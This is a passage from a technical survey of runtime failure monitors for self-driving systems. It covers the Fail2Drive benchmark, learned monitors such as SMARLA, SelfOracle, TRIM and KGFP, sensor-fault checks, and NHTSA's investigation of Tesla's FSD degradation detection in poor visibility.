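Good closed-loop scores can also be misleading if a policy trained on the test situations. *Fail2Drive* addresses this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unusual element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The unusual routes cover 17 kinds of situation. Comparing a policy's driving on the two routes shows how much the unusual element affects it.

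The table gives the success rate, which is the share of routes that each system completed without a traffic violation, averaged over three runs.

| System | Input | Familiar routes | Unusual routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
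| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned systems' average success rate fell by 22.8%, from about 63% of routes to 48%. PlanT 2.0 fell the most, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. Its errors must therefore come from the policy, and better perception would not remove them. The rule-based driver did far better, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these situations. Its score shows that the routes can be completed, but not that hand-written rules handle surprises better than learned policies do.

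Newer systems do better overall but still do worse on unusual routes than on familiar ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists BevAD, a camera-based system, with a success rate of 83.3% on familiar routes and 68.7% on unusual ones.

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined four of the stronger systems in more detail, using a score out of 100 that combines success rate with driving quality. On average, the score fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout, and by 53.6% when the situation called for an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, but its text output described a car or cyclist that did not exist.

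In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four systems' scores fell from about 100 points to 0. TransFuser++ hit the wall even though it had lidar. It also failed to avoid some large obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data but had no bounding box. A monitor that compared the planned path directly with the lidar points should catch both failures.

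CARLA's images and traffic are only partly realistic, and commercial fleets train on much more varied data than these research systems do, so the size of the fall can't be applied to a Waymo or a Tesla. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that good performance in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for safe driving on real roads.

### Small changes to the scene

A small change to the scene can determine whether a policy reacts at all. In *Fail2Drive*'s construction scenes, TransFuser++ fell from 33 points to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the sign remained but the cones were gone, although it still had the sign's exact position as input. The two systems had apparently learned to change lanes in response to different cues rather than to the blocked road itself. These figures rest on very few routes, since the 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of situation,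 or about six pairs each.

The same tendency causes unnecessary manoeuvres. PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a construction site that was not in its way, and swerved again for a mailbox that stood where a cone would usually be.

Some changes cause smaller errors. When snow or stickers partly covered a stop sign, SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line. The other three systems were unaffected, so an anomaly monitor that flagged every altered sign would raise mostly unnecessary alarms for them. The monitor might also raise no alarm when cones are missing, because the scene could look like an ordinary street.

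### Value estimates and predictors of unsafe episodes

Many reinforcement-learning policies calculate a Q-value for each possible action. This is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Low Q-values for every action predict a poor outcome whatever the car does, so a monitor can use them as a warning sign. However, these estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

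Zolfagharian and colleagues built a monitor called SMARLA that learns which patterns of Q-values come before an accident. It works as follows:

1. Engineers run the finished policy many times and label each episode as safe or unsafe. For the motorway task they used 4,000 episodes, of which 222 ended in a collision.
2. The monitor divides each Q-value by a fixed number and rounds up. States with the same results for every action form one group. With a divisor of 0.2, Q-values of 3.47 and 3.05 become 18 and 16, and so do 3.55 and 3.15. This reduced 115,730 motorway states to 136 groups.
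3. A random forest, which averages the answers of many simple decision trees, learns which combinations of groups tend to occur in unsafe episodes.
4. During a new episode, the forest estimates the chance of an accident after every step. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval exceeds 50%.

The table shows the results on 1,000 new episodes of each task. In Cart-Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain-Car, it rocks a weak car back and forth to get up a hill.

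| Task | Unsafe episodes caught | False alarms | Average warning before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The monitor was nearly perfect on the two toy problems but much weaker on the one involving traffic. Its recall there was 68% and its false-alarm rate was about 5%, counting episodes rather than frames. More than half of its alarms were false, and it sometimes warned only one step ahead. A version that also counted how often the car visited each group predicted accidents better later in an episode, but it raised 67 false alarms.

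Even the motorway task is much simpler than real driving. It has no camera images, pedestrians, junctions or weather, and the car chooses between five actions instead of planning a continuous path. The policy also crashed in 6% of episodes. If a better policy crashed in one episode out of 10,000 and the monitor performed equally well, there would be about 490 false alarms for every crash. The monitor needs hundreds of recorded accidents to learn from, and for a good policy these would have to come from a simulator.

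SMARLA also requires Q-values, which a policy trained purely by imitation doesn't produce. A predictor can use other signals instead. Advani and colleagues used the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path to predict large planning errors by VAD, an end-to-end planner, with an AUROC of 0.924. A later section examines this result.

### Disagreement and checks on the planned path

Engineers can also train several policies from different random starting points and compare their plans. Suppose five policies plan to be 20, 21, 20, 19 and 8 metres ahead after three seconds. The last one plans to brake, perhaps for something the others missed, and the wide spread can trigger an alarm. *AutoAgent0* cites a related system, SODA-MPC, which has a single planner but several networks that predict how pedestrians and others nearby will move. It switches to a more cautious controller when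 those predictions disagree too much.

Policies can disagree when there is no danger, since two may plan to pass an obstacle on opposite sides and both paths may be safe. If all five policies have learned the same shortcut and mistake the photograph on the wall for open road, their plans will match closely even though they are all wrong. Running five policies also takes about five times the computing power of running one, unless they share some of their layers.

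A monitor can check whether the planned path leads to a collision without any knowledge of how the policy works. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for end-to-end systems. The monitor projects the car and nearby road users three seconds ahead, enlarges their outlines to allow for error and looks for overlaps. It counts a predicted collision as a warning only if the expected time of impact is no later than it was in the previous frame. When enough recent frames contain a warning, a simpler backup driving system takes over.

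In CARLA tests with TCP, UniAD and VAD, the monitor and its backup driver together prevented 64% of violations. That figure depends partly on how well the backup driver handled each situation, so it is not the monitor's recall. The monitor uses the same cameras as the driving network, so it can miss the same objects.

*AutoAgent0* reduces this dependence with a separate detection module that checks for differences between camera and lidar data. A rule-based check then compares the planned path with the corrected scene. Adding this system improved the *Fail2Drive* results of all three driving networks tested, mainly by preventing collisions. Some runs with the system ended with the car stopped because the system could not find an acceptable way around the obstacle.

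## Checking the sensor data

A monitor that compares a planned path with nearby obstacles can't catch an unsafe path if mud on the lens hides the obstacles, so engineers can also check the sensor data before the driving network uses it. Direct checks measure known faults, such as dirt or glare, while learned monitors measure how much an image differs from those recorded in normal driving, whatever the cause.

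### Direct checks for known faults

Each check in the table compares a simple measurement with a limit that engineers choose. Most of the checks need no neural network, but all of them can give misleading results.

| Problem | What software can measure | What can mislead the check |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or water on the lens | Patches that stay the same while the car moves | Clear sky, or part of the car's own body |
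| Glare | Share of pixels at maximum brightness | Snow or a white truck |
| Fog or dust | Contrast and sharpness of edges | A plain wall or an empty road |
| Weak lidar signal | Number and strength of returns | Open ground with few objects |
| Timing fault | Time stamps and frame counters | A wrong clock |

For glare, the position of the bright pixels matters as much as their number. A pixel at maximum brightness retains no detail. Even if such pixels fill only 2% of the image, they may hide a vehicle ahead. A good check therefore gives most weight to the part of the image that shows the road ahead.

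A thin film on the lens is harder to detect than a spot of mud because it blurs the whole image. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation between the lens and the outer cover of Tesla's cameras, which the car sometimes fails to detect. The article gives no figures for how often this happens.

The effect of fog depends on distance. If an object has contrast C₀ up close, its contrast at distance d is

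C = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where β measures the thickness of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With 100 metres of visibility, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if fog affects laser light as much as visible light, only 5% of the usual signal returns from that object.

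The visibility limit for the alarm should depend on the car's speed. Suppose a car takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 120 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only about 41 metres from 15 metres per second. Visibility of 100 metres is therefore dangerous on a motorway but may be harmless in town.

Some problems don't need an alarm because the car can correct them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility to exclude such conditions, including general rain, which wipers can deal with, darkness, which headlights can, and some bright light, which exposure settings can. A monitor can give these remedies time to work and then measure the image again.

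Timing faults can affect clear images. At 30 metres per second, a camera frame that arrives 0.1 seconds late shows the road from 3 metres further back. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same clear frame, every copy passes the tests for glare and contrast. Software can detect a frozen camera by checking that the frame counter advances and that the image changes while the car moves.

### Checking the operational design domain

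The car should also check whether current conditions lie inside its operational design domain. Location, speed and time of day are easy to check against a list of approved conditions, but weather is harder. If a company approves its cars only for visibility above 150 metres, the car has to estimate visibility with the same sensors that fog impairs. A weather service can help, but it may not report a dust cloud on one stretch of road.

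This check requires the manufacturer to set clear limits, because without a weather limit the monitor has no boundary to check. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Full Self-Driving (FSD) "can operate in all conditions", and a company post that said it can drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla whether these statements match what the system can do.

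### SelfOracle and the autoencoder

Engineers can't write a direct check for every unusual image. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented a learned monitor called SelfOracle, an early attempt to predict a driving network's crashes while it drives. It needs only the camera image, not the network's internal activations or output, and works as follows:

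1. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it only on normal driving. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. The monitor compares the original image x with the rebuilt image x′. The anomaly score is the mean squared error, e = (1 / WHC) × Σ(x − x′)². W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum covers every pixel in every channel.
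3. Engineers fit a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving. This is a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with a shape set by α and a scale set by β.
4. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold at θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(e) is the share of the fitted curve that lies below e. With ε at 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of normal images should stay below.
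5. During driving, the monitor averages the scores of the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds θ.

In one example, α was 15 and β was 392. The average score was therefore 15 / 392 ≈ 0.038, and the threshold was about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

Stocco and colleagues justify the gamma curve by assuming that the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal distribution. But if thousands of pixels varied independently, their average error would barely change from image to image. A gamma curve with α = 15 has a standard deviation of 26% of its mean, so the pixel errors tend to rise and fall together. The curve is therefore best treated as a convenient fit that engineers must check on new data.

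Averaging prevents one odd frame from triggering the alarm. Five scores of 0.03, 0.03, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.03 average 0.048, which is below both thresholds. If conditions gradually worsen and the scores rise from 0.05 to 0.09 in equal steps, the average is 0.07 and the alarm sounds. The monitor detects unusual images rather than forecasting a crash directly, so it gives early warning only if the images become unusual some time before the car gets into trouble.

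### SelfOracle's simulator test

Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor on three networks that steered a simulated car from camera images at up to 30 miles per hour. They recorded 124,638 training images on three tracks in normal conditions. They then ran 72 simulations on the same tracks, nine in normal conditions and the rest with rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or a combination. The weather and light varied in 60-second cycles.

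The recordings were divided into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if its window ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a crash or road departure. The table gives the results for the autoencoder with the highest recall at the 5% setting.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Recall | False-alarm rate, normal conditions | False-alarm rate, altered conditions | Share of alarms that were false, altered conditions |
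|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 72% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 68% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but the detailed results show a 4.6% rate at that recall, or roughly 55 false alarms per hour of normal driving. The stricter setting reduced this to about two per hour but missed 44% of the crashes and road departures. A later section covers how to choose between such settings.

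The claim that SelfOracle gives up to six seconds' warning also needs care. It comes from a separate comparison, in which the monitor's scores were still useful 60 frames before a crash. Stocco and colleagues warn that the test's design may explain this result, because the altered conditions always contained a fairly high level of anomalies. The monitor may have raised an alarm six seconds before a crash because of rain that was present throughout, rather than because of a sign that the car was about to leave the road.

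SelfOracle still did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with a sample of training images. DeepRoad's recall was 33% at the 5% setting, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in altered conditions. Stocco and colleagues had to rebuild DeepRoad from its published description because its code was unavailable.

The choice of autoencoder mattered a lot. A version that predicted each image from the preceding ones had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the 0.924 of the version in the table. But with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 10% of the failures. It raised no false alarms in normal conditions, so its threshold was probably too high.

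The results also depended on how well the car drove. One driving network, Chauffeur, had 121 crashes and road departures that SelfOracle could have predicted, compared with 196 and 209 for the other two. About 80% of the alarms for Chauffeur were false, compared with about 67% for the others. SelfOracle scores only the image, so it can't adjust for a network that handles rain better.

### Why pixel error is a poor measure of danger

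Mean squared error gives every pixel equal weight, regardless of what it shows. Suppose an image has 200 × 66 pixels, the size that the tested driving networks used, with values from 0 to 1. A distant pedestrian measuring 4 × 10 pixels fills 40 of the 13,200 pixels. Even if the autoencoder made the maximum squared error of 1 on all 40, the score would rise by only 40 / 13,200 ≈ 0.003. With the example thresholds above, the score of an average image must rise by 0.027 to trigger the alarm at the 1% setting.

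A harmless change can easily cause that increase. If low sun brightens the whole image and the rebuilt version is off by 0.17 at every pixel, the score rises by about 0.17², or 0.029. The alarm then sounds even if the driving network steers well in that light.

Engineers could divide the image into 30 tiles of 20 × 22 pixels and score each one separately. A pedestrian who fell inside a single tile could raise that tile's score by up to 0.09, enough to trigger an alarm. But each tile could also raise a false alarm. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 26% of normal frames would trigger at least one.

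Smaller tiles also don't help if the autoencoder rebuilds the pedestrian well. And a score based on the image can't show that a detector has missed an ordinary pedestrian in good light. Pixel error is therefore better for detecting fog, darkness and other changes to most of the image than for detecting missed objects.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

Millions of Tesla cars have a monitor designed to warn the driver when the cameras can't record the road well enough. NHTSA calls it a degradation detection system. FSD relies on cameras alone, so the supervising driver has to respond in these conditions. Tesla developed the system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and added it to new and existing cars through a software update.

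NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By the time NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

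In its closing summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor shared a weakness with the driving network because both depended on the same cameras.

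On the same day, NHTSA began a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis called EA26002. It covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, not just those in which the monitor has failed. NHTSA's opening document for EA26002 (2026) adds six recent incidents that may be related.

### Tesla's updates to the system

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and the agency had concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

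Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the method works well against glare, it can't recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

In a letter of 2 July 2026 containing 24 requests, NHTSA asked about two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requested the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the alarm threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These requests suggest that Tesla's monitor relies at least partly on trained classifiers.

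NHTSA also asks Tesla about any changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of missed detections. The answer could show whether Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the question alone isn't evidence that it did.

The letter also asks Tesla to divide the warning time into intervals. The first runs from when the fog, dust or glare comes into view to when the system recognises it. Others run from recognition to the driver's alert, and from the alert to when FSD switches off. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during each second of delay, so a monitor may correctly recognise every dust cloud and still warn the driver too late.

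A timely alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities or that they had to intervene.

### What the investigation has established

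The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate the monitor's recall or false-alarm rate. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, so they include no cases in which an alert came in time and the driver avoided a crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes of this kind consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

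Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false detections. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article, described it as continuing.

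The investigation is still open, and NHTSA's letter refers to an "alleged defect", not an established one. An engineering analysis can end with a recall or with the case closed. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

The investigation has revived a dispute about Tesla's decision to remove radar. The argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail in different conditions. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, and radar works better than cameras or lidar in thick fog. Radar also did better than lidar in the heavy-snow test described earlier.

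快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, says that Musk overruled Tesla's own engineers when they warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It adds that Musk later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. 快科技 argues that such radar is now common, so this reason is harder to defend.

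The available account of Tesla's side is second-hand. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk argues that conflicting data from several types of sensor confuses the system and is riskier than relying on one type. The article says that Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but then abandoned it on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio (the amount of useful information relative to noise). Tesla relies instead on camera networks trained on large amounts of real driving data.

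To see why conflicts between sensors matter, suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of vehicles and a radar misses 5%. Suppose also that each reports a non-existent vehicle in 1% of frames, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Vehicles missed | Frames with a false vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 1% |
| Either sensor reports a vehicle | 1% | About 2% |
| Both sensors report a vehicle | 24% | 0.01% |

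Reacting when either sensor detects a vehicle almost eliminates missed vehicles but doubles false detections. Waiting for both to agree makes the car miss more vehicles than it would with the camera alone. Musk's concern therefore has a basis, but the risk depends on how engineers combine the data. In the heavy-rain test mentioned earlier, the researchers blamed the worse detection on a simple method of combining radar and lidar.

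Another argument for using only cameras, their lower cost, has weakened. 试驾备忘录 reports that most major Chinese carmakers combine several types of sensor and that lidar now appears in cars priced at around 100,000 yuan. Comparing companies' crash records would not settle the dispute, because their cars also differ in software, routes and supervision.

Tesla's records could provide a fairer comparison, since the company has used FSD both with and without radar. NHTSA has asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar. It also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as targeting the decision to remove radar. The document's title suggests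 support for radar, but the strength of its evidence can't be judged from the title.

A monitor could benefit from a second sensor even if the driving network used only cameras. If radar detected a large object ahead and the camera network did not, the monitor could raise an alarm without working out which was right. Radar also picks up harmless objects such as overhead signs, so the monitor would need a way to distinguish these from a stopped vehicle.

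## Checking the network's internal activity and its outputs

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a clear, ordinary image that passes every check on the sensor data. A monitor has to examine the network's internal activations, or the boxes, lanes and path it outputs, to catch this kind of error.

### Distance from normal activations

Many activation monitors store the values a network's units produced on familiar data and raise an alarm when new values are too far from them. As a simplified example, suppose a network has two units instead of thousands, and they produced the values (1, 2), (2, 1), (5, 5), (8, 9) and (9, 8) in five frames that the network handled correctly. Both units average 5, and they rise and fall together.

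Engineers can measure how far a new frame is from these in several ways:

- A box monitor flags any value outside its unit's stored range, which here is 1 to 9 for both units.
- A nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance to the closest stored frame, or the average distance to several of the closest.
- The Mahalanobis distance compares a frame's distance from the average with how much normal frames vary in the same direction. If z is the new frame's list of values, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix (a table of how the units vary together), then d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

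| New frame | Inside the box? | Distance to nearest stored frame | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (8, 2) | Yes | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| (10, 10) | No | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The frames (8, 8) and (8, 2) are equally far from the average, at √18 ≈ 4.2. But the stored values have a variance of 19.6 along the diagonal on which both units rise, and only 0.4 across it. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 18 / 19.6 ≈ 0.9 for (8, 8) and 18 / 0.4 = 45 for (8, 2). The box monitor misses (8, 2) because each value is normal by itself, and it flags (10, 10) even though that frame continues the usual pattern. Engineers can instead fit a small box around each cluster of stored frames. These boxes would exclude (8, 2), but also (6, 6), a frame that is probably harmless.

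All these methods measure how unusual a frame is, which is only loosely related to whether the network is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour monitor on a camera-based person detector. The monitor's AUROC was 0.543 on ordinary photographs, barely better than guessing, and 0.689 on cartoons, paintings and other unfamiliar images. Advani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to normal activations. It predicted large errors by the lane network LaneSegNet with an AUROC of up to 0.729, but its AUROC for predicting bad plans by the end-to-end planner VAD was only 0.500 to 0.526.

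Box monitors can also miss most of a network's failures, as a test from aviation shows. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) attached a box monitor to the last layer of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network failed on 20% of 2,212 test images. The monitor caught a fifth of those failures and flagged 8% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Adding a check of the aircraft's position and a simple check of brightness, colour and edges raised the share of failures caught to 48%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 39%.

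Dario and colleagues then added noise to the images. At the heaviest setting, the network failed on 82% of them, and the box monitor caught only 6% of the failures. The simple image check caught all the failures because it rejected every image. Noise disturbs the internal values that the box monitor depends on, so Dario and colleagues recommend screening out damaged images before they reach the network. The box monitor also reads one set of values for each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when the network misses a runway.

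### TRIM: predicting missed objects from lidar activations

A monitor can learn from labelled failures instead of measuring distance alone. TRIM, the missed-object monitor for the CenterPoint lidar detector, does this as follows:

1. Each layer of CenterPoint produces many channels. A channel is a grid, seen from above, that shows where one learned feature is strong. The best version of TRIM reads two early layers, with 128 and 256 channels.
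2. For each channel, the monitor calculates five statistics over the whole grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. That makes 384 × 5 = 1,920 numbers per frame.
3. A small network reads these numbers for the latest four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the chance that CenterPoint has missed an object in the newest one.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained the small network on 22,507 NuScenes frames, 3,040 of which contained a failure, and left CenterPoint unchanged. The statistics cover the whole grid, so they contain no positions and the alarm can't show where the missed object is.

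A nearest-neighbour monitor using the same kind of statistics had an AUROC of 0.617. Training on labelled failures raised this to 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with four. Earlier frames can contain useful evidence because objects often disappear gradually, for example as a van hides more and more of a cyclist, but the gain from them is small. The four-frame monitor scored 0.736 on a separate set of scenes used during development, so the choice of scenes may matter more than the extra frames. Longer sequences barely helped in a version that read three layers, where AUROC stayed within 0.005 for any length from two to eight frames.

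Early layers were the most useful. Statistics from a late layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.637, and adding them to those from the two early layers lowered the score. Early layers use a finer grid, which suits objects with only a few lidar points.

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor to predict failures in later frames, with an AUROC of 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. These versions may partly be detecting failures that have already begun, because an object that CenterPoint misses now will often still be missing half a second later. Computing time is not an obstacle, since the statistics take less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card and the small network takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

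### Why confidence did worse than guessing

In the same test, an alarm based on CenterPoint's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. It treated a low score for the highest-scoring box in a frame as a sign of failure. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest it did so poorly because frames with a failure tend to contain more objects.

Suppose one frame shows an almost empty road with a single distant car, which CenterPoint detects with a score of 0.6. Another shows a busy junction with twelve road users. CenterPoint detects all but one of them, a pedestrian, and gives the nearest a score of 0.95. The alarm ranks the first frame as more dangerous. Having more objects in view makes a miss more likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one box gets a very high score.

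Reversing the alarm, so that high confidence counts as a warning, would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.436 = 0.564. That is better than guessing, but only because the reversed alarm picks out busy scenes. The result doesn't rule out better uses of confidence.

TRIM's statistics probably reflect how crowded a scene is. Yatbaz and colleagues did not compare TRIM with a monitor that only counts the boxes, so it is unclear how much of TRIM's score comes from detecting crowded scenes rather than actual misses.

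### KGFP: comparing a detector with a general vision network

KGFP (Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction), the monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues, brings in a network that was not built for detection. DINO is a general vision network that learned from a huge number of images without labels. KGFP compares its description of an image with that of YOLOv8, a camera detector:

1. The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects. DINO summarises the same image in 768 numbers.
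2. Trained layers combine the two sources and produce two lists of 64 numbers, one for the detector and one for DINO.
3. The monitor calculates their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.
4. Training moves the lists together for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and apart for images in which it missed someone. In use, a similarity below 0.843 triggers the alarm.

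Two random lists of 64 numbers, treated as vectors, are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. So if a strange image makes either network produce nonsense, the monitor should raise an alarm by default.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO that contained 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full set and 84.5% of those in the images KGFP accepted. The percentage rose because KGFP removed difficult images from the count, not because it found people YOLOv8 had missed.

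How useful this is depends on how many images KGFP rejected, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, but that figure excludes rejected images in which YOLOv8 had missed someone. The published results do allow us to calculate a minimum for the number of people in rejected images. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 people in total. Even if all of them were in accepted images, where it found 84.5% of the people, those images could contain at most 6,930 / 0.845 ≈ 8,200 people. The rejected images must therefore have contained at least 24% of all the people, and probably more, since a rejected group photograph usually includes some people whom YOLOv8 found.

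An application that sorts photographs can set rejected ones aside, but a car has to keep driving through the scene, so every rejected frame is an alarm that needs a response.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, average recall on accepted images rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, while a nearest-neighbour monitor reached 32.8%. In bad weather, the most relevant of these categories to driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results.

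On familiar images, the gain depended more on the detector's own features than on comparing directions. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary trained output layer, recall was still 83.7%, but a monitor trained on DINO's features alone reached only 69.1%.

None of the tests used driving data. Running DINO beside the detector adds a lot of computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay, but they suggest reducing the computation by checking only some video frames.

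### Whether activations add anything to the outputs

Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors work better with access to a network's activations than with its outputs alone. They trained small monitors for LaneSegNet and VAD on activations, on outputs, and on both together.

For LaneSegNet, the output monitor received 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and width. For VAD, it received 24 numbers, which described the car's motion, the route command and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

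| Failure to predict | Activations only | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m out on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

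For VAD, "outputs" includes the car's motion and the route command, which are inputs to the planner but are available without opening it up.

Monitoring outputs alone worked better than monitoring activations alone in every row, and adding activations to outputs made no statistically clear difference. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). Another way of combining the two changed it by +0.007 (−0.002 to +0.015). Adding activations is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit in this test, but it could have a small one.

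The comparison for VAD may favour the output monitor, because the planned path is part of the definition of most of these failures. Advani and colleagues therefore included contact with the road edge, which also depends on a map that the output monitor never received. The output monitor still did better. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, one of the failures that matter most, the two kinds of monitor scored almost the same and neither did well (0.705 for activations and 0.703 for outputs).

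A monitor can also score well by recognising the type of manoeuvre, so one that raises an alarm at every junction could get a high AUROC while giving the car little useful information. The route command alone predicted errors in direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

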